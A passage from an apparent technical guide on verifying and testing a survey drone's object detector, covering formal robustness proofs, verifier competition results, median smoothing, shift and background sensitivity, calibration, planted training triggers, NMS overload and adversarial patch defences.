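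and a tester wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6 for x between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. The first term is at most (x + 1)/2, as before. The program subtracts the second term, so it needs a line that lies below ReLU(x − 0.5). Any line s × (x − 0.5) with a slope s between 0 and 1 will do. A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 1 for y. A slope of 0.25 makes x cancel out and gives 0.75, which is the best that any slope achieves. An extension called α-CROWN searches for such slopes automatically, but 0.75 is still too high to prove the property.

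The remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately:

1. If x is at most 0.5, the second term is 0. Over this shorter range the first term is at most (x + 1)/3, so y is at most 0.5.
2. If x is at least 0.5, both terms are straight lines and y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5.

Both cases stay below 0.6, which completes the proof. But each ReLU whose input may be positive or negative can double the number of cases. Twenty such ReLUs can produce more than a million cases, and a detector can have many thousands of them. Verifiers therefore split only the ReLUs that most affect the bound and process many cases at once on a graphics chip.

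### From uncertain edges to a guaranteed overlap

These methods give a range for each of a box's four coordinates, but the property concerns IoU, which is not a weighted sum of those coordinates. Suppose the ground-truth box has corners at (10, 10) and (50, 50), the predicted box has corners at (12, 12) and (50, 50), and the verifier has shown that each predicted coordinate can move by at most 2. The predicted box's left and top edges are then between 10 and 14, and its right and bottom edges are between 48 and 52.

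One way to bound the IoU is to apply the interval rules to each operation in its definition. The ground-truth box has an area of 40 × 40 = 1,600.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted area | 34 × 34 = 1,156 | 42 × 42 = 1,764 |
| Shared area | 34 × 34 = 1,156 | 40 × 40 = 1,600 |
| Area covered together | 1,600 + 1,156 − 1,600 = 1,156 | 1,600 + 1,764 − 1,156 = 2,208 |
| IoU | 1,156 / 2,208 = 0.52 | 1,600 / 1,156 = 1.38 |

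The upper bound of 1.38 is impossible, since IoU can't exceed 1. The lower bound of 0.52 is correct but too pessimistic. It combines the area of the largest predicted box, from (10, 10) to (52, 52), with the overlap of the smallest one, from (14, 14) to (48, 48). No single box has both that area and that overlap.

Cohen and colleagues derived the exact bound. They showed that moving any one edge closer to the corresponding edge of the ground truth raises the IoU, wherever the other three edges are. The lowest IoU therefore occurs when every edge is at one end of its range, which leaves 16 boxes to check. Here the worst one runs from (14, 14) to (48, 48). It lies inside the ground truth, so its IoU is 1,156/1,600 = 0.72. If the ranges are so wide that the left edge could pass the right one, the box can shrink to nothing and the lowest IoU is 0.

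The difference can decide whether a proof succeeds. If each coordinate could move by 3 instead of 2, the exact worst-case IoU would be 0.64 and the separate rules would give 0.41. With a limit of t = 0.5, only the exact calculation would prove the box stable.

### A runway detector and very faint noise

Cohen and colleagues tested both calculations on a small convolutional network that finds a runway. The network reads images of 256 by 256 pixels and returns a single box, so it needs no NMS. They selected 40 simulated images of approaches to one airport, Reykjavík, in clear weather, and set t to 0.5. These are the shares of boxes they could prove stable when they used CROWN for the network:

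| Largest change per value (ε) | In steps of 255 | Exact IoU | Separate rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.10 | 97.2% | 25.0% |
| 0.0006 | 0.15 | 75.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.0008 | 0.20 | 27.8% | 0% |

The percentages are more consistent with 36 images than with 40, so each image accounts for almost three percentage points. The exact calculation makes a large difference and adds almost no computing time compared with bounding the network.

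But the noise is extremely faint. Cohen and colleagues don't state their pixel scale. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0004 is about a tenth of the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can store. Changes this small arise only when a program calculates with fractions, for example when it averages several pixels to shrink an image. When the noise is twice as large, the proof fails for most of the images. The detector may still work on those images, and the bounds may be too loose to prove it.

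During a simulated approach, the guaranteed IoU was lowest when the aircraft was furthest from the runway, and in one image it fell to 0.34. Cohen and colleagues suggest either a separate safety check for this distance or training that includes the IoU bound.

They also looked at a complete landing system, in which a second network finds the runway's corners in a crop around the box. Another research group had verified a network of this type, but the proof succeeded for every image only with noise of up to 0.00000001. Simply combining the two results limits the proof for the whole system to this much smaller value. Even that limit may be too high, because if noise moves the box by a pixel, the second network receives a different crop, which the proof for the original crop doesn't cover.

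### What verifiers could do in 2026

Progress since then is easiest to see in an annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on 30 sets of problems. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised straight lines with branch and bound.

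One set of test cases uses a version of YOLOv2 with its main part replaced by a much smaller network. This detector reads images of 52 by 52 pixels and returns five boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, or 845 boxes in total. The best tool proved 66 of the 72 cases, with an average time limit of five minutes per case. A deliberately simple tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting each case into subproblems proved eight.

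The property requires only that at least one of the 845 boxes still predicts the same object with a confidence above the threshold. It allows any number of false alarms, and it applies to the network's raw output before NMS, so the detector can still miss the object when the property holds. Suppose a truck's left edge is at 200 and its width is 80 pixels. After a small change to the image, the network returns a good box with its left edge at 208 and a poor one at 228, both with the right height and width. The good box has an IoU of 0.82 with the truck, so the property can hold. But the two boxes have an IoU of 0.6 with each other, so if the poor one has a higher score, NMS with an IoU threshold of 0.5 deletes the good one. The remaining box has an IoU of 0.48 with the truck and counts as a miss.

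Verifiers can handle classifiers with far more weights, because a classifier returns only one list of scores and needs no NMS:

| Problem set | Size | Cases | Most proofs by one tool | Most violations found by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced YOLOv2 detector | 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 32 × 32 pixels, up to 3.8 million weights | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 64 × 64 pixels, 3.6 million weights | 200 | 139 | 39 |
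| VGGNet-16 classifier | 150,528 input values, 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 |

These rates can't be used to rank the problems by difficulty. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed the images for which plain CROWN could already prove robustness. Some VGGNet-16 cases change only one pixel, which leaves far less to bound than changing the whole image. The number of weights is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a proof will be.

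The drone's detector has 1,228,800 input values, about 150 times as many as the reduced YOLOv2. One set in the competition had a network with about as many inputs as the drone's detector, but the set contained only six cases, and the tools found a counterexample for each. The competition therefore provides no example of a proof at the drone's image size.

Training a network for robustness makes proofs easier but lowers its accuracy. Training for the detector set used adversarial examples. Another set contains classifiers trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. One network, trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range, classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved the result robust for 66.0%. A network with the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2% correctly, and the result was proved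 robust for 35.5%. A quarry would be unlikely to accept a similar loss in recall in exchange for proofs about faint noise.

### Changes in brightness and viewpoint

A brightness change is easier to bound than noise because it adds the same number to every pixel, so the allowed images form a line instead of a box with thousands of dimensions. Using exact IoU bounds, Cohen and colleagues proved 94.4% of the runway boxes stable for brightness changes of up to 0.004. The noise level that gave a similar result was one tenth as large. For brightness changes of up to 0.008, they proved 66.7% of the boxes stable.

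These changes are one and two steps of 255, while the drone's ODD allows average brightness to vary from 60 to 200. Testers could divide this range into short pieces and prove that the detection does not change within each one. With pieces two steps wide, 70 proofs per image would be enough. This is practical because only a single number varies. Real changes in brightness are more complicated, since a dark image also has more noise relative to the light, and bright areas stop changing once they reach the maximum value of 255.

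A moving camera is harder to handle because objects shift across the pixel grid. Suppose a truck has a stored value of 204 and the gravel beside it has 128. If the camera moves by half a pixel, a pixel at the truck's edge can change by 38 steps even though the scene has not changed. That change is about 190 times the strongest noise in the runway results.

The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP tests whether camera movement can change a classifier's label. It uses a detailed three-dimensional model of indoor scenes to calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel could take as the camera moves. The verifier must then prove that the label stays the same for every combination of pixel values within these ranges. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 cases and found violations in six. The ranges cover every view the camera movement can produce, so a proof is valid for the real movement. They also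 include combinations that no camera position would produce, so a violation may not correspond to a real view.

The movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025°. From 60 metres up, this rotation shifts the drone's view by about a quarter of a millimetre on the ground, while one pixel covers 10 centimetres. The drone's camera may tilt by 5° in either direction. Covering that range around one axis would take 20,000 proofs per scene, and covering two axes would take 400 million.

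### A statistical guarantee for an unmodified detector

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced another approach, median smoothing, which runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of each coordinate. It works with any detector because it treats the whole detector, including NMS, as a black box, but it has a small chance of error.

The median is useful because a few bad copies barely affect it. If a truck's left edge is at 200 in 95 copies and the detector jumps to another truck at 600 in the other five, the mean is 220 but the median is still 200.

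The guarantee limits how far the median can move when someone changes the image before the program adds its own noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of this noise and ε the largest allowed change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. The new median then lies between two percentiles of the coordinates for the original image:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, which gives 0.075 and 0.925. For any image change within the limit ε, each edge stays between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. The guarantee is therefore strong for a box that hardly moves when noise is added.

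The program estimates the percentiles from a sample. With 2,000 copies, they correspond to the 150th and 1,850th values in sorted order. To have 99.999% confidence in each bound, the program has to use more extreme values, roughly the 100th and 1,900th. It then checks the 16 extreme boxes to find the lowest IoU.

A detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order vary between noisy copies of an image, so a program that compared the first box of each list might combine boxes from different trucks. Chiang and colleagues therefore grouped the boxes by label and by their position in a 3 by 3 grid, then sorted each group by location. They also ran a noise-removal program on every copy, because the detector had not learned to handle such strong noise.

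Smoothing lowered YOLOv3's average precision on COCO, at an IoU of 0.5, from 48.66% to 31.93% even without an attack. The guaranteed average precision for changes within the limit was only 4.21%. Two-stage detectors performed better than YOLOv3 without smoothing, but their guaranteed average precision was below 2%. An attack on the smoothed detector reduced recall by only 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues concluded that the guarantee is probably much too pessimistic. A stronger attack might have reduced recall further, so this result suggests a gap between guaranteed and actual performance but does not measure its size.

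Smoothing is also too slow for the drone. If the network needs 5 milliseconds per image, 2,000 copies take 10 seconds, but the next frame arrives after a tenth of a second. Using smoothing only in the laboratory wouldn't help, because the guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, not the original one that the drone would run.

The allowed change is also small if it affects the whole image. A change of 0.36 alters each value by less than a tenth of one step on a 255-step scale when it is spread evenly over all the drone's input values, but by almost two steps when it is concentrated on the 2,400 values of one truck.

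### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A proof normally assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the 32-bit format that most networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. The drone's chip may add in a different order than the proof assumes, so a proof that the score never falls below 0.2500001 may not hold on the drone.

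Rounding can also affect the verifier. A verifier can guard against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value stays between them. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of soundness, but its 2026 entry limits the claim to CPUs, and the tool uses GPUs for large networks.

The organisers of VNN-COMP changed their rules because of such errors. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that slightly exceeded the allowed limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026, a counterexample had to be inside the allowed set, with no tolerance. If its output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, it still earned points but couldn't refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that results very close to the limit can still depend on the software that runs the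 network.

Converting the drone's network to 8-bit integers causes much larger differences. If the conversion changed scores by at most 0.05, a proof that the original network's score stays at or above 0.30 would guarantee a score of at least 0.25 on the drone. But a back-to-back test measures the difference only on the images it includes, and the guarantee requires a limit that holds for every image in the set. The engineers must either prove such a limit or verify the 8-bit network directly.

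Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. On the 3,373 cases in the competition's main problem sets, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did this once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did it 94 times. Vibecheck, which came second, made no such errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

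A good score is weak evidence of soundness when a problem set contains no violations. One set of 200 cases uses a type of network called a vision transformer, and its proposers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, and the next best tool for 123. ACT may be better at this problem, but a program that always output "proved" would have received the same score. The detector set has a similar weakness, because no tool found a violation in any of its 72 cases.

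Other problem sets test for this directly. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are likely to miss, and SAT ReLU converts logic puzzles with known answers into networks. Anyone relying on a verifier for the drone should run it on both. The verifier could provide stronger assurance by writing out its proof so that a small, separate program can check every step. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually.

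### Are proofs about small changes worth the effort?

The main objection to these proofs is that detectors usually fail for reasons other than small image changes. For example, dust with an optical depth of 0.6 and a brightness of 0.7 would raise the pixel value of gravel from 0.5 to 0.59, a change more than 100 times as large as the strongest noise in the runway results. A yellow truck that the detector has never seen is even further from any verified image. These proofs cover only small changes to images that someone has already taken and labelled, whereas the A* proof covers every map the planner could receive.

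Defenders of proofs can argue that a proof rules out failures that no amount of testing can. A detector can pass a thousand tests with random noise and still fail on one particular combination of small changes. A proof covers every such combination, including any that an attacker might calculate.

Some everyday problems also fit this form, such as JPEG decoders whose pixel values differ by a step or two. A proof for every change of up to 2/255, or 0.0078, would show that switching between such decoders, including future ones, can't make the detector miss the truck in a given image. The proofs for the runway detector covered changes only about a tenth that size.

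Testers can extend the result beyond individual images by combining proofs with random sampling. If they draw 299 trucks at random from the ODD and the verifier succeeds for all of them, they can claim with 95% confidence that the detector would find at least 99% of trucks despite any change within the limit. Each truck without a proof counts as a failure, even if the verifier only ran out of time. With 35 proofs out of 36, testers could claim at the same confidence only that the detector would find at least about 87% of trucks, provided the images were a random sample.

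The objection is stronger for the drone as it stands. Its network is far larger than any detector in the competition, its NMS step complicates the property, and dust and unfamiliar trucks are more likely causes of a miss than faint noise. The quarry's engineers would learn more from another day of photographs than from an attempt to prove the whole detector robust. Verification makes more sense for a small network with few outputs, or for one whose design limits how quickly its output can change. Even without a complete proof, a verifier's search for counterexamples is useful, because each one is an actual image that the engineers can run through the drone's software.

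## Weak points of particular detector designs and the tests each one calls for

A verifier searches for failures close to one image. A tester who knows how a detector works can also aim tests at the steps most likely to fail. The procedure suits any algorithm:

1. List the steps of the algorithm.
2. For each step, write down how it could fail by accident and how an opponent could make it fail.
3. Rank the failures by harm and likelihood.
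4. Write one test per failure, with a pass criterion, starting at the top of the ranking.

### The planner and the controller

A* needs an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. To check the estimate everywhere on a map, the tester runs one search backwards from the goal with the estimate set to 0, which gives the true remaining cost from every cell. If the engineers minimise battery use but estimate by distance, testing on a map with a tailwind will reveal the mistake.

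The map can also be out of date. The planner's route stays at least 12 metres from every reported truck, but a truck driving toward the route at 5 metres per second can cover 12 metres in 2.4 seconds. The test therefore moves a simulated truck after its last detection and checks that the planner stops relying on the old position in time.

Repeated replanning is a third risk. Suppose one route is 400 metres long, another is 410 metres, and the detector finds a truck on the shorter one only in every second frame. The planner may switch routes every frame, leaving the drone hovering at the fork until its battery runs low. The test makes a truck appear and disappear repeatedly for a minute and checks that the drone still reaches its goal.

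The controller's motors have limits, which the tester checks with starting errors just below and just above the 10 metres they can correct. Delay is less obvious. If the controller acts on the position from one step earlier, the drone's error follows

x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) − 0.5K × x(k−1)

Without delay, the error shrinks for any K between 0.2 and 4.2, but with one step of delay it shrinks only if K is below 2. At K = 3 with that delay, a steady error of 1 metre turns into a swing that reaches 3.6 metres after five steps and keeps growing, so a controller that passed every test on a fast computer can fail on a slow one.

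### Listing and ranking the detector's failures

| Step | Failure by accident | Failure by design |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the image layer by layer | The score changes when the truck moves by a pixel | Small, calculated pixel changes hide the truck |
| Producing a box for each grid cell | Small trucks get no good box | A printed pattern suppresses the box |
| Scoring the boxes | Unfamiliar ground hides a truck, or a wrong box scores high | A mark planted in the training data hides a truck |
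| NMS | NMS deletes the box of a real truck | A pattern creates thousands of boxes and slows the program |

For accidents, the testers can estimate how much of the permitted miss rate each failure would use up. The drone's detector is allowed to miss 1% of trucks. If 2% of the quarry's trucks stand on a kind of ground that was missing from the training images, and the detector misses a fifth of those, this failure alone makes it miss 0.4% of all trucks, which is 40% of the permitted rate.

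Attacks have no natural rate of occurrence, so the testers ask who would gain from one and what access the attacker would need. An attacker needs only a printer to make a patch, but must have access to the training data to plant a mark. Few people gain from hiding a truck from a survey drone, so attacks rank low at the quarry, though they would rank much higher for a drone that guards a border.

### Detections that change when a truck moves by a pixel

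Five of the network's layers compute only every second position, which shrinks the image from 640 × 640 to 20 × 20. Suppose a filter's responses along one row are 0 0 9 0 0 0. Such a layer computes only the first, third and fifth, which are 0, 9 and 0. If the truck moves one pixel to the right, the responses become 0 0 0 9 0 0, and the layer computes 0, 0 and 0. Real responses spread over several pixels, so they usually weaken rather than vanish.

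Aliasing is an error that arises when a program samples a signal too coarsely for the detail it contains. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) argues that aliasing in downsampling layers, which discard some of their values, makes convolutional networks sensitive to small shifts of the image. It proposes blurring the values slightly before discarding any.

Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, measured how small image shifts affect detectors. They placed each test image, uncropped, on a black background in four positions that differed by at most one pixel in each direction. They searched for the positions that gave the best and the worst overall average precision at an IoU of 0.5. On COCO, the gap between best and worst was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. On aerial photographs, it was 4.8 to 5.8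 points.

The gap is the difference between the score with each image at its best position and the score with each image at its worst. The ordinary score lies in between, so a one-pixel shift lowers it by less than the gap. With shifts of up to 15 pixels, the gap reached 21.5 points for RetinaNet on 100 images, partly because each image had 256 possible positions instead of four. Still, the gap shows that many detections depend on where the object lies on the pixel grid.

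None of the remedies Manfredi and Wang tried removed the problem. Blurring reduced Faster R-CNN's gap from 6.4 to 4.6 points. CenterNet had the largest gap, although its training included randomly cropped images, which should have taught it to ignore position. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) also changes the nonlinear layers and reports networks whose output stays the same under whole-pixel and fractional shifts. But a detector's boxes must move with the target, and they still pass through grid cells and NMS, so testers would also have to measure how shifts affect a detector built this way.

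A truck may also flicker in video because of partial occlusion, changing light, motion blur or changing size, all causes listed in *Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects in video on small computers. The system keeps a confirmed object through missed frames, up to a fixed number in a row, if the last real detection scored at least 0.5.

The drone's testers shift a still image to isolate the effect of position. After five halvings, the coarsest grid has cells 32 pixels wide, so the pattern of sampled positions repeats every 32 pixels. Shifts of 0 to 31 pixels horizontally and vertically give 1,024 copies per truck. For 473 trucks at 5 milliseconds per image, the test takes about 40 minutes. A reasonable criterion is that the detector misses each truck in at most 10% of its positions. If each video frame puts the truck in a random position, the chance of three misses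 in a row is then at most one in 1,000.

### Small trucks that share a grid cell

The original YOLO divided a 448 by 448 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell was 64 pixels wide. Each cell could return two boxes but only one class. Redmon and colleagues conceded that the detector struggled with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds.

The drone detector's finest cells are 8 pixels wide, and each returns only one box. From 120 metres up, a cell covers 3.2 metres of ground. Two trucks 4 metres wide, parked side by side in a row parallel to an edge of the image, have centres at least 10 pixels apart and fall into separate cells. If the row runs diagonally, the centres may be only 7.1 pixels apart in each direction, and both can fall into one cell. A neighbouring cell may still supply the second box, so the testers have to measure whether the detector finds both trucks, using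 closely parked pairs seen from the maximum height.

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) shrank single objects inside COCO photographs and filled in the background around them. Averaged over five detectors, the number of misses among these objects rose by 106%. Rotating objects without shrinking them raised it by 94%. Most photographs show objects upright, so networks trained on them get few rotated examples. A drone films trucks from every direction, so its testers should rotate whole frames by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and compare the results. These rotations only rearrange the pixels, so they add no blur.

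### Reliance on the background and on texture

Zlotnikov and colleagues also moved objects onto new backgrounds, using 1,079 photographs with one object each and the drone's confidence threshold of 0.25. Misses rose by between 90% and 227%, depending on the detector. For a medium-sized YOLO26, misses rose by 159% while average precision fell by 7%, so a tester who looked only at average precision would have noticed little change.

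False alarms fell by a third or more on backgrounds chosen to contain no detectable objects, which makes the result less reassuring.

Lowering the confidence threshold recovers only some of the objects that a detector misses on unlikely backgrounds. On the backgrounds where an object is least likely to occur, the share of objects with any well-placed candidate box fell by 22.5%, but the average score of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. For most of the lost objects, the network had produced no usable box. Testers can check whether a missed object had a low-scoring box or no usable box by rerunning the image with a threshold near zero.

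Pasted objects can look unnatural, which might explain some of the misses. Zlotnikov and colleagues tried several ways of blending them in and saw the same trend. They also sorted the objects in unaltered COCO images by how typical their surroundings were. Misses were 29% to 66% higher in the least typical fifth than in the middle fifth. Objects in odd places may also be smaller or more hidden, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the background. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that detectors depend on the background.

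Adding about 11,000 altered images to YOLO's training set reduced misses on ordinary photographs by 9% to 21%. The number of reported boxes rose by 22% to 36%, so testers should check for false alarms after such retraining.

To check whether the drone's detector relies on tyre tracks, the testers can paint the tracks out of some images and see whether it stops detecting the trucks. They can also run it on images of tracks without trucks and count the false alarms. They should then confirm the results from edited images using real trucks on terrain that was not in the training set.

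Surface texture can mislead a detector in the same way if the detector has learned the look of painted steel instead of the outline of a truck. A tester can check for this with a truck under a tarpaulin, which hides the texture but keeps the outline, and a stack of painted steel panels that isn't shaped like a truck. A detector that misses the truck and reports the panels relies too heavily on texture. One remedy is to repaint the training images in random styles, as Michaelis and colleagues did.

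### Scores that are too high

A detector can be far too confident, as the Air Force's missile detector was. To test for overconfidence, the engineers group the detector's boxes by score and compare the average score in each group with the share of boxes that are right. The drone's results might be:

| Score range | Boxes | Average score | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
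| 0.5 to 0.8 | 400 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 400 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the number of boxes in each group, and here it is 0.06. Each group needs several hundred boxes, because a share measured on 100 boxes can easily be off by 0.05 by chance.

A good result on ordinary images does not carry over to unfamiliar ones, so the testers should repeat the measurement on snow and night images from outside the ODD. The measurement also leaves out missed trucks, which have no box to score. The drone's planner does not use the scores once a box has passed the threshold, and an overconfident false alarm causes only a detour. This failure therefore ranks low unless a run-time monitor depends on the scores.

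### Triggers planted in the training data

Someone who can alter the training data could teach a detector to ignore any truck that carries a certain mark. The detector would perform normally on all other trucks, so a recall test on ordinary images would not reveal the problem. The same problem can arise by accident. If the annotators were told to skip hired trucks, and all hired trucks have a red stripe, the detector may learn to ignore any truck with a red stripe.

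Testing the finished detector is a weak defence because the number of possible marks is unlimited. Testers can add common marks, such as logos, stripes and warning signs, to pictures of trucks and check whether the detector suddenly misses the trucks, but a pass applies only to the marks they tried.

Checking the data is more effective. The engineers should record where every image and label came from and restrict who can change them. They can also train a second detector on a separate, trusted set, run it over the training images, and list every unlabeled truck it finds. People should also review a random sample. If 30 out of 10,000 training images carry the mark, a sample of 1,000 will contain at least one about 96% of the time, though the reviewer must still notice that a label is missing.

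### When NMS deletes a real truck

Two boxes of 60 by 30 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, have an IoU of exactly 0.5. With an NMS threshold of 0.45, a common default, the program deletes the box with the lower score even if each box marks a different truck. With the drone's threshold of 0.5, the program keeps both boxes, because NMS deletes a box only when the IoU is above the threshold.

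Boxes can overlap this much when a camera looks along the ground and one truck partly hides another. In a view from straight above, trucks can't hide each other, but their boxes can still overlap because box sides always run parallel to the image edges. Suppose two trucks, each 16 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, are parked side by side with a gap of half a metre. Their boxes don't touch if the trucks are parallel to an image edge, but at 45 degrees each box is a square 13.1 metres on a side, the squares are offset by 2.1 metres in each direction, and their IoU is 0.54. The drone's NMS then deletes one of the two boxes, even though both are correct detections.

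A higher threshold would keep both boxes but also leave more duplicates. For this drone, neither a deleted box nor a duplicate is dangerous. NMS deletes a box only if the box overlaps one that NMS keeps, so a deleted truck is always close to a reported one. Here the two are 3 metres apart, and the planner blocks everything within 15 metres of the reported truck. A deleted box would matter much more if the quarry used the drone to count trucks, which is why the ranking has to reflect harm as well as frequency.

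The test uses rows of long trucks photographed at several headings, because a row that passes at 0 degrees can fail at 45.

### Overloading NMS

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, showed that an altered image can slow a detector down. The network itself does the same amount of work for every image, but NMS takes longer when more boxes pass the confidence threshold. They added one fixed pattern to every frame of 15 driving videos and ran YOLOv5 on a graphics chip:

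| | Normal frames | Altered frames |
|---|---|---|
| NMS | 3 ms | 40.5 ms |
| Whole frame | 24.7 ms | 62.2 ms |
| Frames per second | about 40 | about 16 |

Processing the whole frame took 2.5 times as long. On separate test images, this pattern raised the number of boxes reaching NMS from about 80 to 19,200, but the detector then found only 18% of the objects it had found before. A weaker pattern left 77% of them detectable and raised the NMS time to 13 milliseconds. Random coloured patterns did not slow the detector, so ordinary noise tests would miss this weakness. Shapira and colleagues added all of these patterns digitally and left tests with a real camera for later work.

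The worst case for non-maximum suppression (NMS) is quadratic in the number of boxes, not factorial as they describe it, because n boxes without overlap need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. The drone's network produces 8,400 candidates, so NMS never needs more than about 35 million comparisons per image.

Because this maximum is known, the drone's testers don't need an attack pattern. They can feed NMS 8,400 small boxes that don't overlap and time it on the drone's own chip. If the frame takes longer than 100 milliseconds, the engineers must decide how the drone should respond. Shapira and colleagues point out that a time limit interrupts detection and a limit on boxes may discard real objects, so either remedy could help the attacker. It would be safer for the drone to treat an unusually large number of candidates as a fault and climb.

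### Testing with adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern designed to make a detector err, for example by missing an object or detecting one that isn't there. Unlike the faint changes that verifiers test, a patch can alter a small area by any amount.

A test should vary whatever changes the pattern's appearance to the camera:

| Factor | Why it matters | Levels for the drone |
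|---|---|---|
| Distance | Fewer pixels show the pattern from further away | 40, 80 and 120 metres |
| Angle | The pattern turns and looks compressed | Four headings |
| Print | Colours fade, and dust or folds hide detail | New and dusty |
| Light | Glare and shade change the contrast | High and low sun |

These make 48 conditions. From 60 metres up, a poster 1 metre wide covers only 5 pixels of the network's input, so small stickers are unlikely to have much effect on this drone.

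The testers also need to define a successful attack. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted a photograph as a success if the detector returned no box for the person with both a score and an IoU above 0.5. A detector that uses a score threshold of 0.25 in flight would report some of the people who count as hidden under this rule, so the test should use the same threshold as in flight. The test also needs a control, such as an ordinary printed sheet of the same size, because covering part of a truck can cause a miss even without an adversarial pattern.

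The usual sample-size calculation doesn't apply here because it assumes that the trials resemble what the drone will encounter, whereas an attacker chooses the pattern, place and time. The worst result across the 48 conditions is therefore more informative than the average, and a pass covers only the patterns tested.

Results from edited images do not reliably predict results in the field. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compared patches on vehicles with patches off them. The off-vehicle patches had the strongest effect in digital images, but the on-vehicle patches were generally more effective when photographed from the air, probably because a patch on the vehicle moves with it and stays visible.

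Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patches at up to 9 metres, from different angles and at five light levels. The patches were less effective at longer range, where the detector's average precision for people rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. They were also less effective in brighter light. Defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on.

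### How defences have fared

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences on 11 detectors. Without a defence, digital patches designed to hide people reduced average precision, averaged over the detectors, to 31 out of 100. The best defence, NutNet, which finds and removes suspicious areas, raised this to 77, but its lowest result was 56. PAD reached 76 but took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a drone. On photographs of printed patches, several other defences did better than PAD because it often misclassified people as patches.

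The defence that located patches most accurately did not restore detection best, so testers should judge a defence by how many trucks the detector finds with that defence in place.

Defences seem weaker when the attacker knows about them. Zheng and colleagues found that many defences could be bypassed by attacks designed around them, although PAD held up well. A single set of printed clothes from Zhang and colleagues succeeded in 96% of photographs against an undefended Faster R-CNN and in more than 64% against each of nine defended versions. A supplier's claim that a defence stops known patches is therefore weak evidence. Testers should ask whether anyone has attacked the defence with full knowledge of how it works.

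Two of the defences have mathematical guarantees, which hold only up to a stated number and size of patches. In one test with a single patch on each person, YOLOv3 scored 69 with either of these defences and 87 with NutNet, which has no guarantee.

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, changed the detector itself. They limited its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input:

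size of output change ≤ L × size of input change

If three layers have constants of 2, 3 and 0.5, the whole network's constant is at most their product, 3. Lébé and colleagues rebuilt the layers of SSD, an established single-stage detector, so that almost all had a constant of 1. They then attacked both versions with small changes spread over the whole image and measured average precision at an IoU of 0.5:

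| Images | Size of change | SSD, clean | LipSSD, clean | SSD, attacked | LipSSD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 3 | 78.7 | 56.6 | 0 to 2.6 | 16.6 to 52.0 |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 1 | 79.8 | 76.8 | 20.9 to 34.8 | 65.3 to 76.4 |
| LARD (runways) | 1 | 95.1 | 94.8 | 1.6 to 16.0 | 20.3 to 47.7 |

The ranges cover six kinds of attack for every dataset except runways, where they cover four. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares, as in median smoothing. For runways and roads, making the detector more robust reduced accuracy only slightly. For Pascal VOC, which has 20 kinds of object, the loss of accuracy would be too great for most uses. Training took about twice as long, but the finished detector runs no slower.

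The changes used to test LipSSD were faint. A change of size 1, spread evenly over a runway image, alters each value by about 0.14 of a step on the 255-step scale. A patch that covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes every value by half the full scale has a size of 8.7, far outside the tested range. LipSSD also offers no certificate of robustness, because the part that places the boxes has no limit on how much a change in the image can alter its output, and the program still uses NMS. It may be a good starting point for a detector that needs to withstand small changes, but the results don't show that it withstands patches.

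### Other detector designs

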